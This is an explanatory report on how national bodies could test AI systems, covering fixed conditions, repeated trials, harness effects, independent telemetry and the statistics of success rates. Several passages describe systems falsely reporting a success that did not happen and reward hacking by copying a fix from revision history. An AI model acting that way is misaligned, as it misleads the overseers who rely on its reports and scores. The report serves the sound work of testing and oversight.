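# National testing of AI systems with fixed conditions, repeated trials and independent records

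## What is being proposed, and what do its terms mean?

An AI evaluation is a test in which people give an AI model, or a product built around one, a set of tasks and score the results. Companies run evaluations before they release a model. Several governments also run them, partly to learn whether a model could help someone break into computer networks and partly to judge whether firms and public bodies can rely on it. A bad result can lead a company to postpone a release or restrict how the public may use the model. The methods are young, and according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), AI companies and outside evaluators agree that current methods fall far short of ensuring that AI systems behave as people intend.

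One response is to lay down how a national testing body should work. The proposal has five parts. The body should:

1. hold the conditions of each test fixed, and write them down;
2. run every test repeatedly;
3. collect its own record of what happened during each attempt;
4. test the whole system that people use, with the software around the model included;
5. oblige the companies that build or sell access to these systems (the providers) to supply standard measurements of what the systems can do and how far the results depend on settings.

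As of October 2026, no government or standards body appears to have published these five parts together. Different organisations recommend different ones, and some have much stronger backing than others.

### From answering questions to doing work

A model, in the strict sense, is a trained network that turns an input into an output. Testing one used to mean typing a prompt and having a person or a program mark the answer. This was a reasonable test of a chatbot because people used chatbots in much the same way, typing text and getting text back. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes accuracy on a fixed set of questions as an imperfect but often adequate stand-in for the quality of such models.

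On 29 May 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, a guide for outside evaluators. It explains that models can now use tools, keep track of information over many steps and act within a larger piece of work. How well they do therefore depends on the setting of the task and on the software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness. A harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never finishes with a simpler one.

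OpenAI has an interest here, since it is one of the companies whose products the evaluators test, and it asks those measuring its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding harness. But Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body, makes the same distinction between models and systems. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives examples in which a general-purpose model invents a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot invents a refund policy, and a more autonomous system processes the wrong refund or claims an action that it never took. A list of exam questions could catch the invented fact but not the wrong refund, because an exam has no refund to process.

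Question tests are still useful for finding out whether a model can answer graduate-level science questions, and they are inexpensive to run in bulk. They fail when the concern is what the model's output goes on to cause.

### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system can repair a program that prints the wrong due date on every invoice dated 29 February. El Filali and Bedar favour tasks of this sort because fixing bugs is everyday work for programmers, unlike solving the puzzles in many older tests. A trial is one complete attempt at the repair, from a clean start to a score.

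The tester begins by copying the faulty program into a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from live systems, and writes the task in a few sentences. The tester also sets a budget of, say, 100 steps, an hour, and a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. El Filali and Bedar point out that for a system that acts, the input includes the tools and the starting state of the files as well as the wording of the task. Mistakes can occur even at this stage. For example, if the scoring program expects the repair in one particular file and the task never names that file, the trial measures whether the system guesses the right file.

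Next the harness builds the prompt by combining the task with standing instructions and a description of each available tool, such as tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model turns this prompt into output, which can only be text. It cannot open a file itself, so its output includes a request, known as a tool call, to open the file that calculates due dates.

Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocks around a model, and they can act on the prompt, the tool call or the final answer. A filter meant to stop hackers might block a model's search for a software fault because it resembles an attack. The trial would then end in failure even though the model could have repaired the fault. For this reason, OpenAI wants reports to state how many attempts were spoiled by refusals.

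If nothing blocks the call, the harness runs it and adds the file's contents to the model's next input. The model produces another output, perhaps a request to run the program with a February date, and the cycle starts again. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, built the same cycle for language models that fly drones. Their harness sends the model the operator's request and a list of 98 tools, executes the model's calls, returns the results, and repeats until the model signals that the mission is complete.

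After many steps, the accumulated text can exceed what the model can process at once, and the harness has to condense or drop some of it. If it drops the error message that located a fault, the model may search for the fault again and use up the budget. This is one reason the harness affects how well the system performs. In *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), de Macedo lists four things every harness must have: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools for perceiving and changing its surroundings; some management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. De Macedo also distinguishes this kind of harness from what testers have long called a "harness", the program that feeds tasks to a system and collects the scores. In the five-part proposal, the word means the software that works around the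 model during the task.

The trial ends when the model outputs a message that the job is done or when the budget runs out. The tester's scoring program then runs its own check on the final state, meaning the files as the system left them, and records a success or a failure. For instance, it might print invoices for several leap years. A closing message announcing a successful repair should not count as evidence by itself. Systems sometimes hit an obstacle and report a success that did not happen. De Macedo argues that better instructions do little to prevent this, and that ordinary code has to compare the report with the actual files.

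Telemetry is the set of records that builds up during a trial, such as tool calls, network traffic, file changes and costs. Much of it may come from the harness, and a provider that runs the harness on its own computers holds those records. Telemetry is independent when the tester collects it through channels that neither the system under test nor its provider controls. In the invoice trial, the tester could log every file change and network connection from outside the sandbox. Ramos Silva and Burke ran the cycle in their own software, outside any provider's cloud, and they credit that choice with giving them a complete audit trail.

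The "system" is the model together with its harness, tools and safeguards. The "configuration" is the exact system plus every test setting, including the model version, the budget and the reasoning setting, which controls how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. A score describes a configuration, but reports often attach it only to the model's name, and much of the proposal follows from that difference.

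### The error that each part guards against

Fixed conditions help testers avoid mistaking a change in the test for a difference between systems. If one system has an hour for the invoice repair and another has ten minutes, their scores are weak evidence of which is better at repairing programs. OpenAI's playbook therefore calls for keeping the tasks, scoring and budget constant whenever the claim is that one system outperforms another. It cites METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new conditions.

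Repeated trials reduce the risk of mistaking luck for ability. The same system may repair the program in one trial and fail in the next. A single success shows that the system can make the repair, and one success may be all an attacker needs, but it shows very little about how often the repair will work. El Filali and Bedar therefore overstate the case when they write that a single correct output proves nothing.

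Tests need repeated trials even when conditions are carefully controlled. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a preregistered study of language models used as measuring instruments over a shared online service. The engineering checks passed, but the measurements were still unreliable. The study concludes that even byte-identical requests give a tester no assurance of getting the same reading the next day. Part of the reason is that the service did not guarantee identical outputs for identical inputs.

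Independent telemetry guards against mistakes about how a system reached a result. Suppose the folder with the invoice program also holds its revision history, which contains the corrected version. The system finds that version and copies it. The invoices now print correctly and the scoring program records a success, but nobody has learned whether the system can repair a fault. OpenAI lists this flaw among the shortcuts that spoil tests. It is an example of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without showing the ability being tested. Testers could detect the shortcut from a log of the files the system opened. The provider's log might also reveal it, but the testers would then be relying on the company whose product they are testing.

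Failures need the same scrutiny. In the drone experiments, some tools reported progress on a whole mission when their underlying software had data only on single legs of the flight, and the models acted on those reports. Ramos Silva and Burke counted the failures caused by their own instruments separately from the models' failures, and flew the affected trials again on a corrected server. Without a detailed record, they could not have separated the two and would have attributed all the failures to the models.

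Testing the whole system guards against judging a product by one component. A model that can run the invoice program after each change can find out whether its repair worked, while the same model without that tool has to guess. Singapore AISI therefore advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do, and to reproduce its tools, filters and memory in the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies evaluations, told NPR that each step from testing a model to testing a system to testing several systems working together adds sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. A body that adopts whole-system testing will therefore probably need to repeat its trials more often than one that only asks a model questions.

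The fifth part is compulsory provider diagnostics. The provider would have to supply a standard set of measurements of capability and of configuration sensitivity, which is how much a result changes when a setting, harness, tool or budget changes. This guards against treating a score as a fixed property of a product when it depends on a setting that the tester never varied. A public body may have time to test only two or three configurations of the invoice repairer, while the provider has probably tried many more. The diagnostics might give the repairer's success rate at several budgets, with and without the ability to run the program. Because the provider has the most to gain from these numbers, they are more useful as a guide to which configurations the tester should check than as a replacement for the tester's own trials.

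### Who recommends which part

Fixed conditions and repeated trials are the parts of the proposal with the strongest official support. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. In separate statistical work, NIST found that more trials per question can make an estimate more precise when the aim is to generalise beyond the questions in a test. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, a new NIST programme tests systems on data hidden from their developers and scores them with common metrics.

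The nearest thing to an international text is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The guidance recommends applying the same scoring to every model and weighing the number of trials against the cost. It does not recommend holding prompts and settings constant in every case, because a prompt poorly suited to a model is not very informative when the aim is to find the best that the model can do. Drawing out that best performance is called elicitation, which the guidance covers at length.

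But the document does not cover tests of tool-using systems, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. The network's members plan to agree further guidance with particular attention to such systems, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). For now, the case for whole-system testing rests on companion pieces like Singapore's and on companies' own advice.

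Independent telemetry has only partial support. Singapore AISI tells evaluators to study logs and compare a system's actions with its reports of those actions. It does not require them to collect the logs through channels outside the provider's control, which is the more demanding part of the idea.

Compulsory diagnostics have even less support. The closest law is Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires evaluation by standardised protocols, but only from providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. El Filali and Bedar observe that the Act gives little detail on what such an evaluation should contain. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023, proposes using public purchasing instead. Under the proposal in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), federal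 agencies could require every system they buy to come with evidence of which constraints were checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. Neither the Act's evaluation duty nor Taylor's plan requires measurements of configuration sensitivity. OpenAI's playbook is closer in content. It recommends that evaluators' reports specify the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and budget, and show how the result depends on them, but its recommendations are not binding.

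Taylor also objects to a testing body funded by the AI companies, because the measurement would then happen inside the institutions being measured. A government tester has a similar problem. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for advanced cyber capability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises that arrangement for lacking outside validation and calls for federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors. The five parts would make a national body less dependent on providers, but they don't provide for anyone to check the body itself.

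## Why is a single trial not enough?

A system's score can vary widely between attempts at the same task, so a single trial can be misleading. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports ten attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5 at one task, each with a different random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices). GPT-5 got a perfect score six times, 0.81 three times and zero once, for an average of 0.84. A tester who ran only one of these attempts would have had a 60% chance of recording a perfect score and a 10% chance of recording zero.

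Testing a system once on each task is still common. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports results on five published tests of tool-using systems. The system had one attempt at each task in four of those tests and three attempts in the fifth, Claw-Eval.

### Where the differences come from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. In the invoice repair, the model might have a 70% chance of starting by reading the due-date file and a 30% chance of starting by running the program, so two identical trials can begin differently. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely one.

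Even setting the temperature to zero does not make trials identical. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the operations can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps seven digits gets 0 if it adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, but gets 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1. Providers' servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons why results vary at temperature zero, along with the way chips schedule parallel calculations. The paper also notes that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

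These numerical differences are usually tiny. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compared the probabilities that three models gave for identical prompts when the layout of the computation changed. The average shift ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 percentage points across the models, and the largest shift was 1.88. None of the three was a frontier model running on a provider's service. A shift that small matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but a long trial has thousands of tokens and probably a few near-ties.

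Tools also add variation. Suppose the harness stops any command that runs for more than 30 seconds, and the invoice program's tests take 29 seconds on a quiet machine and 31 on a busy one. The system gets a test result in one trial and an error message in the next. Web pages also change between visits. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model scored perfectly on removing duplicate records and on retrying after errors. Both missed a third of the records on a task where page contents kept changing, but Claude Fable 5 got a perfect score on that task too.

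Small differences then grow over many steps. If a system reads the wrong file early in a repair, everything it does afterwards may follow from that mistake. If a task has 32 steps and every step must succeed, a system with a 96.3% chance of success at each step completes the task about 30% of the time. With a 98.4% chance at each step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and systems often recover from errors, so the relation is looser in practice, but a small change at each step can still double the final success rate.

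### Three successes in ten, then six

Results from an existing 32-step task of this kind show how little ten trials can settle. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The institute later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model), which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

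It is tempting to say that the newer checkpoint is twice as good. A confidence interval is a check on that. It gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results, and a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The textbook method takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts a margin, but it works badly with few trials. After ten failures in a row it gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved that success was impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed success rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

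(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 11% to 60%, and the interval for 6 in 10 runs from about 31% to 83%. A true rate of 45% falls well inside both. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two results directly.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3, in either direction. If the checkpoint made no difference, the 9 successes would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 20 attempts, and a split that uneven would occur about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they treat a difference as established.

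So the completions do not establish whether the newer checkpoint is better or only equally good, though a doubling is still the best single guess. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint, using up to 5 billion tokens for each, to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

The earlier checkpoint failed to complete the institute's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, and The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview has since become the first model to complete both. That is some further evidence of improvement, though its weight also depends on how many attempts each checkpoint had. Step counts are useful too, because they show how far a failed attempt got, which a record of completions alone does not. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model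 in the first round.

As evidence that a model can carry out the whole attack on that network without human help, the first three successes were already enough.

### At least once, or every time

Whether a rate of 30% is high or low depends on how many times someone will try and what they need from those tries. Two measures express this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a system succeeds at a task with probability p, and the trials are independent of each other, then:

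- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

A system that succeeds 90% of the time will get through 8 trials without a failure only 43% of the time. A system that succeeds 99% of the time will do so 92% of the time. A system that succeeds only 30% of the time will still succeed at least once in 10 trials 97% of the time.

Pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed, suits questions of reliability. If a public office uses a system to process refunds, every customer needs the refund to be right. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, suits questions of misuse, because an attacker who fails nine times may need only one success. A body that tests for both purposes should report both measures, since a single average hides how unreliable the system is over many cases and understates what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly.

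The 97% is uncertain when applied to "The Last Ones", because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. Over that range, the chance of at least one success in ten runs from about 68% to almost 100%. Pass@k also assumes that failures have no consequences for the attacker. The AI Security Institute says that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. On a defended network, someone might notice the first failed attempt and lock the intruder out before the second. An attacker also has to recognise a success. That is easy with a break-in, but someone who asks for ten versions of a dangerous recipe may be unable to tell which one works.

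Testers also have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because putting a test's average score into these formulas can give the wrong answer. Suppose a system has an average success rate of 90% across ten tasks. If it succeeds 90% of the time on every task, it will on average complete 43% of the tasks in all eight of eight trials. If it always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth, that figure is 90%. Testers can calculate pass^k for each task only if they have run each one several times.

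*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses this idea to separate two kinds of weakness. Its "ceiling" is the share of tasks a model passes on at least one attempt, and its "floor" is the share it passes on every attempt. A lower ceiling means the model can no longer do some tasks at all, while a wider gap between ceiling and floor means it does more tasks only some of the time. On simpler versions of the tasks, the gap was 9 to 11 points for the two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On compound versions, the ceiling fell for all 13 models compared, and Sol's gap grew from 9 points to 27, so Sol lost both ability and consistency. A single attempt per task would have shown a lower pass rate without separating the two losses.

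### When nothing goes wrong

A tester may be looking for a rare disaster, such as a system deleting a database, and see none. That result is more reassuring the more trials were run. If the disaster has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n trials can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

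A clean record over 300 trials is consistent with one failure in every 100 uses. The shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials slightly overstates the limit when there are few trials. For ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities that do not show up in a test. Claude Opus 4.6 had ten runs at "The Last Ones" with the full budget and finished none of them, which is compatible with a true completion rate as high as about one in four. An attacker who made a hundred runs might well succeed.

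No realistic number of trials can show that the worst outcomes are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. It would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe to show by testing alone that a system meets this target. Besides testing, engineers in such fields analyze how a system can fail and limit the damage a failure can do. A national body would have to do the same wherever one failure in a thousand uses is too many.

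### More trials or more tasks?

So far the trials have all been attempts at one task. A test usually has many tasks, and its score is meant to indicate how well the system would do on work outside the test. Repeating trials helps less with this than one might expect.

Suppose a test has N tasks, the system attempts each one K times, and the score is the average over all the trials. If the tasks are a random sample from a wider population of tasks, the variance of the score is:

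(between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / N

Between-task variance measures how much the tasks' success rates vary around their average. Within-task variance measures how much a single task's outcome varies from trial to trial. For a task with success rate p, this variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when the task succeeds half the time. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the test's score and the score on an unlimited number of such tasks.

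With 100 tasks, and between-task and within-task variances both equal to 0.10, one trial per task gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Ten trials per task reduce it to only 3.3. Even infinitely many trials would leave it at 3.2, because repetition reduces only the within-task part of the variance. Running the same thousand trials on a thousand different tasks would give 1.4. Even 200 tasks with one trial each would give 3.2, slightly better than a thousand trials on the original 100 tasks. NIST's statistical finding that more trials per question can make an estimate more precise is correct, but the benefit shrinks quickly with each added trial, and more trials cannot replace more tasks.

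Repeated trials are necessary because a tester who runs each task once cannot tell a system that succeeds 72% of the time on every task from one that always succeeds on 72% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Running a few trials on each of many tasks is often a good compromise, especially since creating a new task usually takes more work than rerunning an old one.

Repeating trials helps more when only the tasks in the test matter. An agency might want to know whether an update has made a system worse at 100 standard repairs, and not care about any others. The tasks are then no longer a sample from a larger set, so the between-task variance drops out, leaving only the within-task variance divided by K × N. In the same example, the standard error is 3.2 points with one trial per task and 1.0 with ten.

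A report therefore has to state which population its margin of error refers to. The intervals for Mythos Preview refer only to "The Last Ones". That is N = 1 in the formula, so a thousand more attempts would not establish how Mythos Preview would perform on a different company's network. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) goes further and argues that a claim of reliability makes sense only for specified users and conditions of use. On this view, finding faults and measuring reliability require different tasks, because unusual, difficult tasks may expose more unknown faults, while tasks that resemble everyday use give better evidence of how often the system will fail its users.

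Repeating trials does not fix a faulty task. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong in every trial, and the stable result looks reliable. Such errors are common. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Two senior reviewers independently approved each of the 100 everyday tasks in *ShellBench* (2026). Of the 26 other tests in its comparison, only seven are reported to have had at least two people check every task.

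### How consistent are current models?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University provide the broadest evidence on repeated trials of tool-using systems. They tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Every system attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

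Systems that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, leaving a clear gap between pass@k and pass^k. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their token use varied widely, especially on GAIA. Most handled tool failures well, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning caused many of them more trouble.

The group also combined consistency, resistance to such disturbances, and the accuracy of a system's confidence in its own work into one reliability score. Over 24 months of new releases, that score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. This finding comes from two tests, each run with one harness. Twenty-six tasks are also very few, and with the variances from the example above, five trials on each would leave a standard error of nearly 7 points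 in an estimate for customer-service work in general. The researchers add that running systems at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy.

The researchers measure consistency by taking each task's success rate p over the five runs, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the results. A task that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. With unlimited runs, a task that succeeds half the time would score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, which makes erratic systems look more consistent than they are. The researchers found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and they suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Part of the explanation may be that a weak model scores as perfectly consistent on the tasks it fails every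 time. For a testing body, pass^k is the safer headline figure because it gives no credit for consistent failure. The consistency figures should be quoted from the 2026 conference version, since readers found a mistake in how an earlier draft stated the calculation.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy alone ensures consistency only when it is perfect or nearly so, and that current models are nowhere near that level on realistic tasks. They also acknowledge that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be a poor one. How much consistency is needed depends on whether someone checks the work. They say that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

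Models come much closer to perfect accuracy on easy questions, but they still answer inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 544 short prompts that most people can answer, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to be right consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn, so none of the variation came from a harness.

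The best five of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They all scored 100% on the lenient version of the family measure, which requires at least one success. On family pass^4, the strict version, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ran from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Some gap is unavoidable, since four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being correct are all correct only 89% of the time. Still, the results show that a model can score in the high nineties on single attempts and be quite unreliable. Of the remaining wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

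*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models came ahead of Google's best, so the ranking does not look self-serving. The leading model failed 7.6% of prompt families, and one wrong answer can fail a whole family. Rojas misreads this figure as meaning that the leader gets roughly one easy question in thirteen wrong. On individual prompts, the best five models were wrong between one time in 50 and one time in 25.

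Those rates also don't describe everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it fills the exam with questions that models are unusually likely to miss. The bias will continue because Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to send in everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The exam can show whether models are getting more consistent on known weak spots. To find out how often they fail ordinary users, a tester would have to sample the questions those users ask.

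## How much do the harness and tools change the result?

Changing the harness around a strong model usually moves its score by a few percentage points, but for some models the change is ten points or more. A harness that raises one model's score can also lower another's. This is a cautious reading of seven studies from 2026 whose headline figures look incompatible. In one study, the choice of harness matters almost eight times as much as the choice of model, while in another the model matters about five times as much as the harness.

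### Two opposite headlines

The case for a large effect comes from a position paper. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models under three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source programs that a system has to repair. Every combination ran twice, with at most 50 steps per trial. The minimal harness kept the whole history of a trial in the model's context and did not retry a failed tool. The improved harness condensed the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The full harness also made the model check its work at each step and could return to an earlier saved state. These are the average shares of tasks solved:

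| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal harness to the full one raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while swapping models under the same harness changed the score by at most 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the variance of each model's scores across harnesses averaged 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models under the same harness (2.37). They also compared every pair of models under every pair of harnesses, and the ranking reversed in six of the nine comparisons. For example, GLM-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5.4 under the minimal and improved harnesses but higher under the full one.

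The overall gain is convincing, because every model improved with each better harness in both runs. The evidence for the reversals is much weaker. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 trials, and in the first run those leads were ties. The ratio of 7.8 also depends heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked models with nearly identical coding scores on a public leaderboard and built the harnesses to be unequal, so harnesses were likely to matter more than models before anyone ran a trial. Zhang and colleagues say that the ratio is not universal and limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability.

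In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from a far larger experiment. They tested eight models, from flagships such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to the small GPT-5-nano, on 6,627 tasks from 54 existing tests. Each model attempted every task three times in a common harness, Terminus-2, and three times in its provider's own harness (Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's). After adjusting for the difficulty of each test, the best and worst models differed by 0.451, where a perfect score is 1. The best and worst harnesses differed by 0.087, so the gap between models was 5.2 times the gap between harnesses.

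It was also predictable that the model would matter, since the study compared a flagship with a nano model. No model ran in another provider's harness, so the study cannot show how GPT-5.4 would do in Claude Code, or whether Codex works better with OpenAI's models than with others.

### Running every model under every harness

A crossed design fills that gap. Every model runs under every harness, several times, on the same tasks. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this with five open-weight models (models whose trained networks anyone can download), five harnesses and 107 simulated medical tasks. With three runs of each combination, that came to 8,025 trials. They then split each run's average score into five terms:

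score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

The model effect is how far a model's average over all the harnesses lies from the overall average, and the harness effect is the same thing for a harness. The interaction is whatever remains of a combination's average after adding those effects, so it captures whether a particular harness suits a particular model. The run-to-run deviation is how far a single run lies from the average for its combination. If every combination has the same number of runs, the squares of these effects, summed over all the runs, add up exactly:

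total variation = model part + harness part + interaction part + repeat part

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models under three harnesses, on tasks that included 45 of the hardest in SWE-bench Verified. A small example from its data, using two of the models (HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) and two of the harnesses, shows how the split works. The harness mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else, while OpenCode is a full product with file tools and automatic condensing of the history. The table gives the number of tasks solved in each of two runs.

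| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 23.75 |
| Average | 22.75 | 24.75 | 23.75 |

HY4-Preview solved 4.5 more tasks than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent and 4.5 fewer in OpenCode, so the ranking depends on which harness a tester uses. The models' averages across the two harnesses are identical, so the model effect is zero. The models solved two more tasks on average in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, so the harness effects are +1 for OpenCode and −1 for mini-SWE-agent. Based on those effects alone, HY4-Preview would be expected to solve 22.75 tasks in mini-SWE-agent. It solved 25, and the extra 2.25 is the interaction, which has the same size in all four combinations of model and harness.

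The interaction between model and harness accounts for 73% of the variation across the eight runs (40.5 of a total sum of squares of 55.5), the harness alone for 14% (8), repeats for 13% (7) and the model alone for none (0). Which model does better in these runs therefore depends on the harness.

The flip appears whichever run one picks from each cell, but this table was hand-picked from the 63 such two-by-two tables in Liu and Han's data, so it does not show how common flips are. The flip may also occur only on hard tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the rest of SWE-bench Verified.

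The same calculation gives very different results for two whole studies. In MedicalHarness, averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and repeats for 18%. In the scores that Zhang and colleagues published, the shares are about 3% for the model, 87% for the harness, 9% for the interaction and 1% for repeats. Both studies used crossed designs and repeated their runs, so bad design alone doesn't explain the difference. The shares depend on which models and harnesses a study includes.

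Testers also cannot tell from the ratio that Zhang and colleagues report whether a harness helps every model or only one, which determines whether rankings flip. They need the four-part split for that. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction between model and harness enters both of the ratio's variances, so the ratio exceeds one exactly when the harness part is larger than the model part.

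### The same data can support either headline

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models under seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, once each, along with 26 tasks involving images and other media. On the 274 tasks, six of the seven harnesses gave at least one model its best score. The gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points for nine of the models, but 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose.

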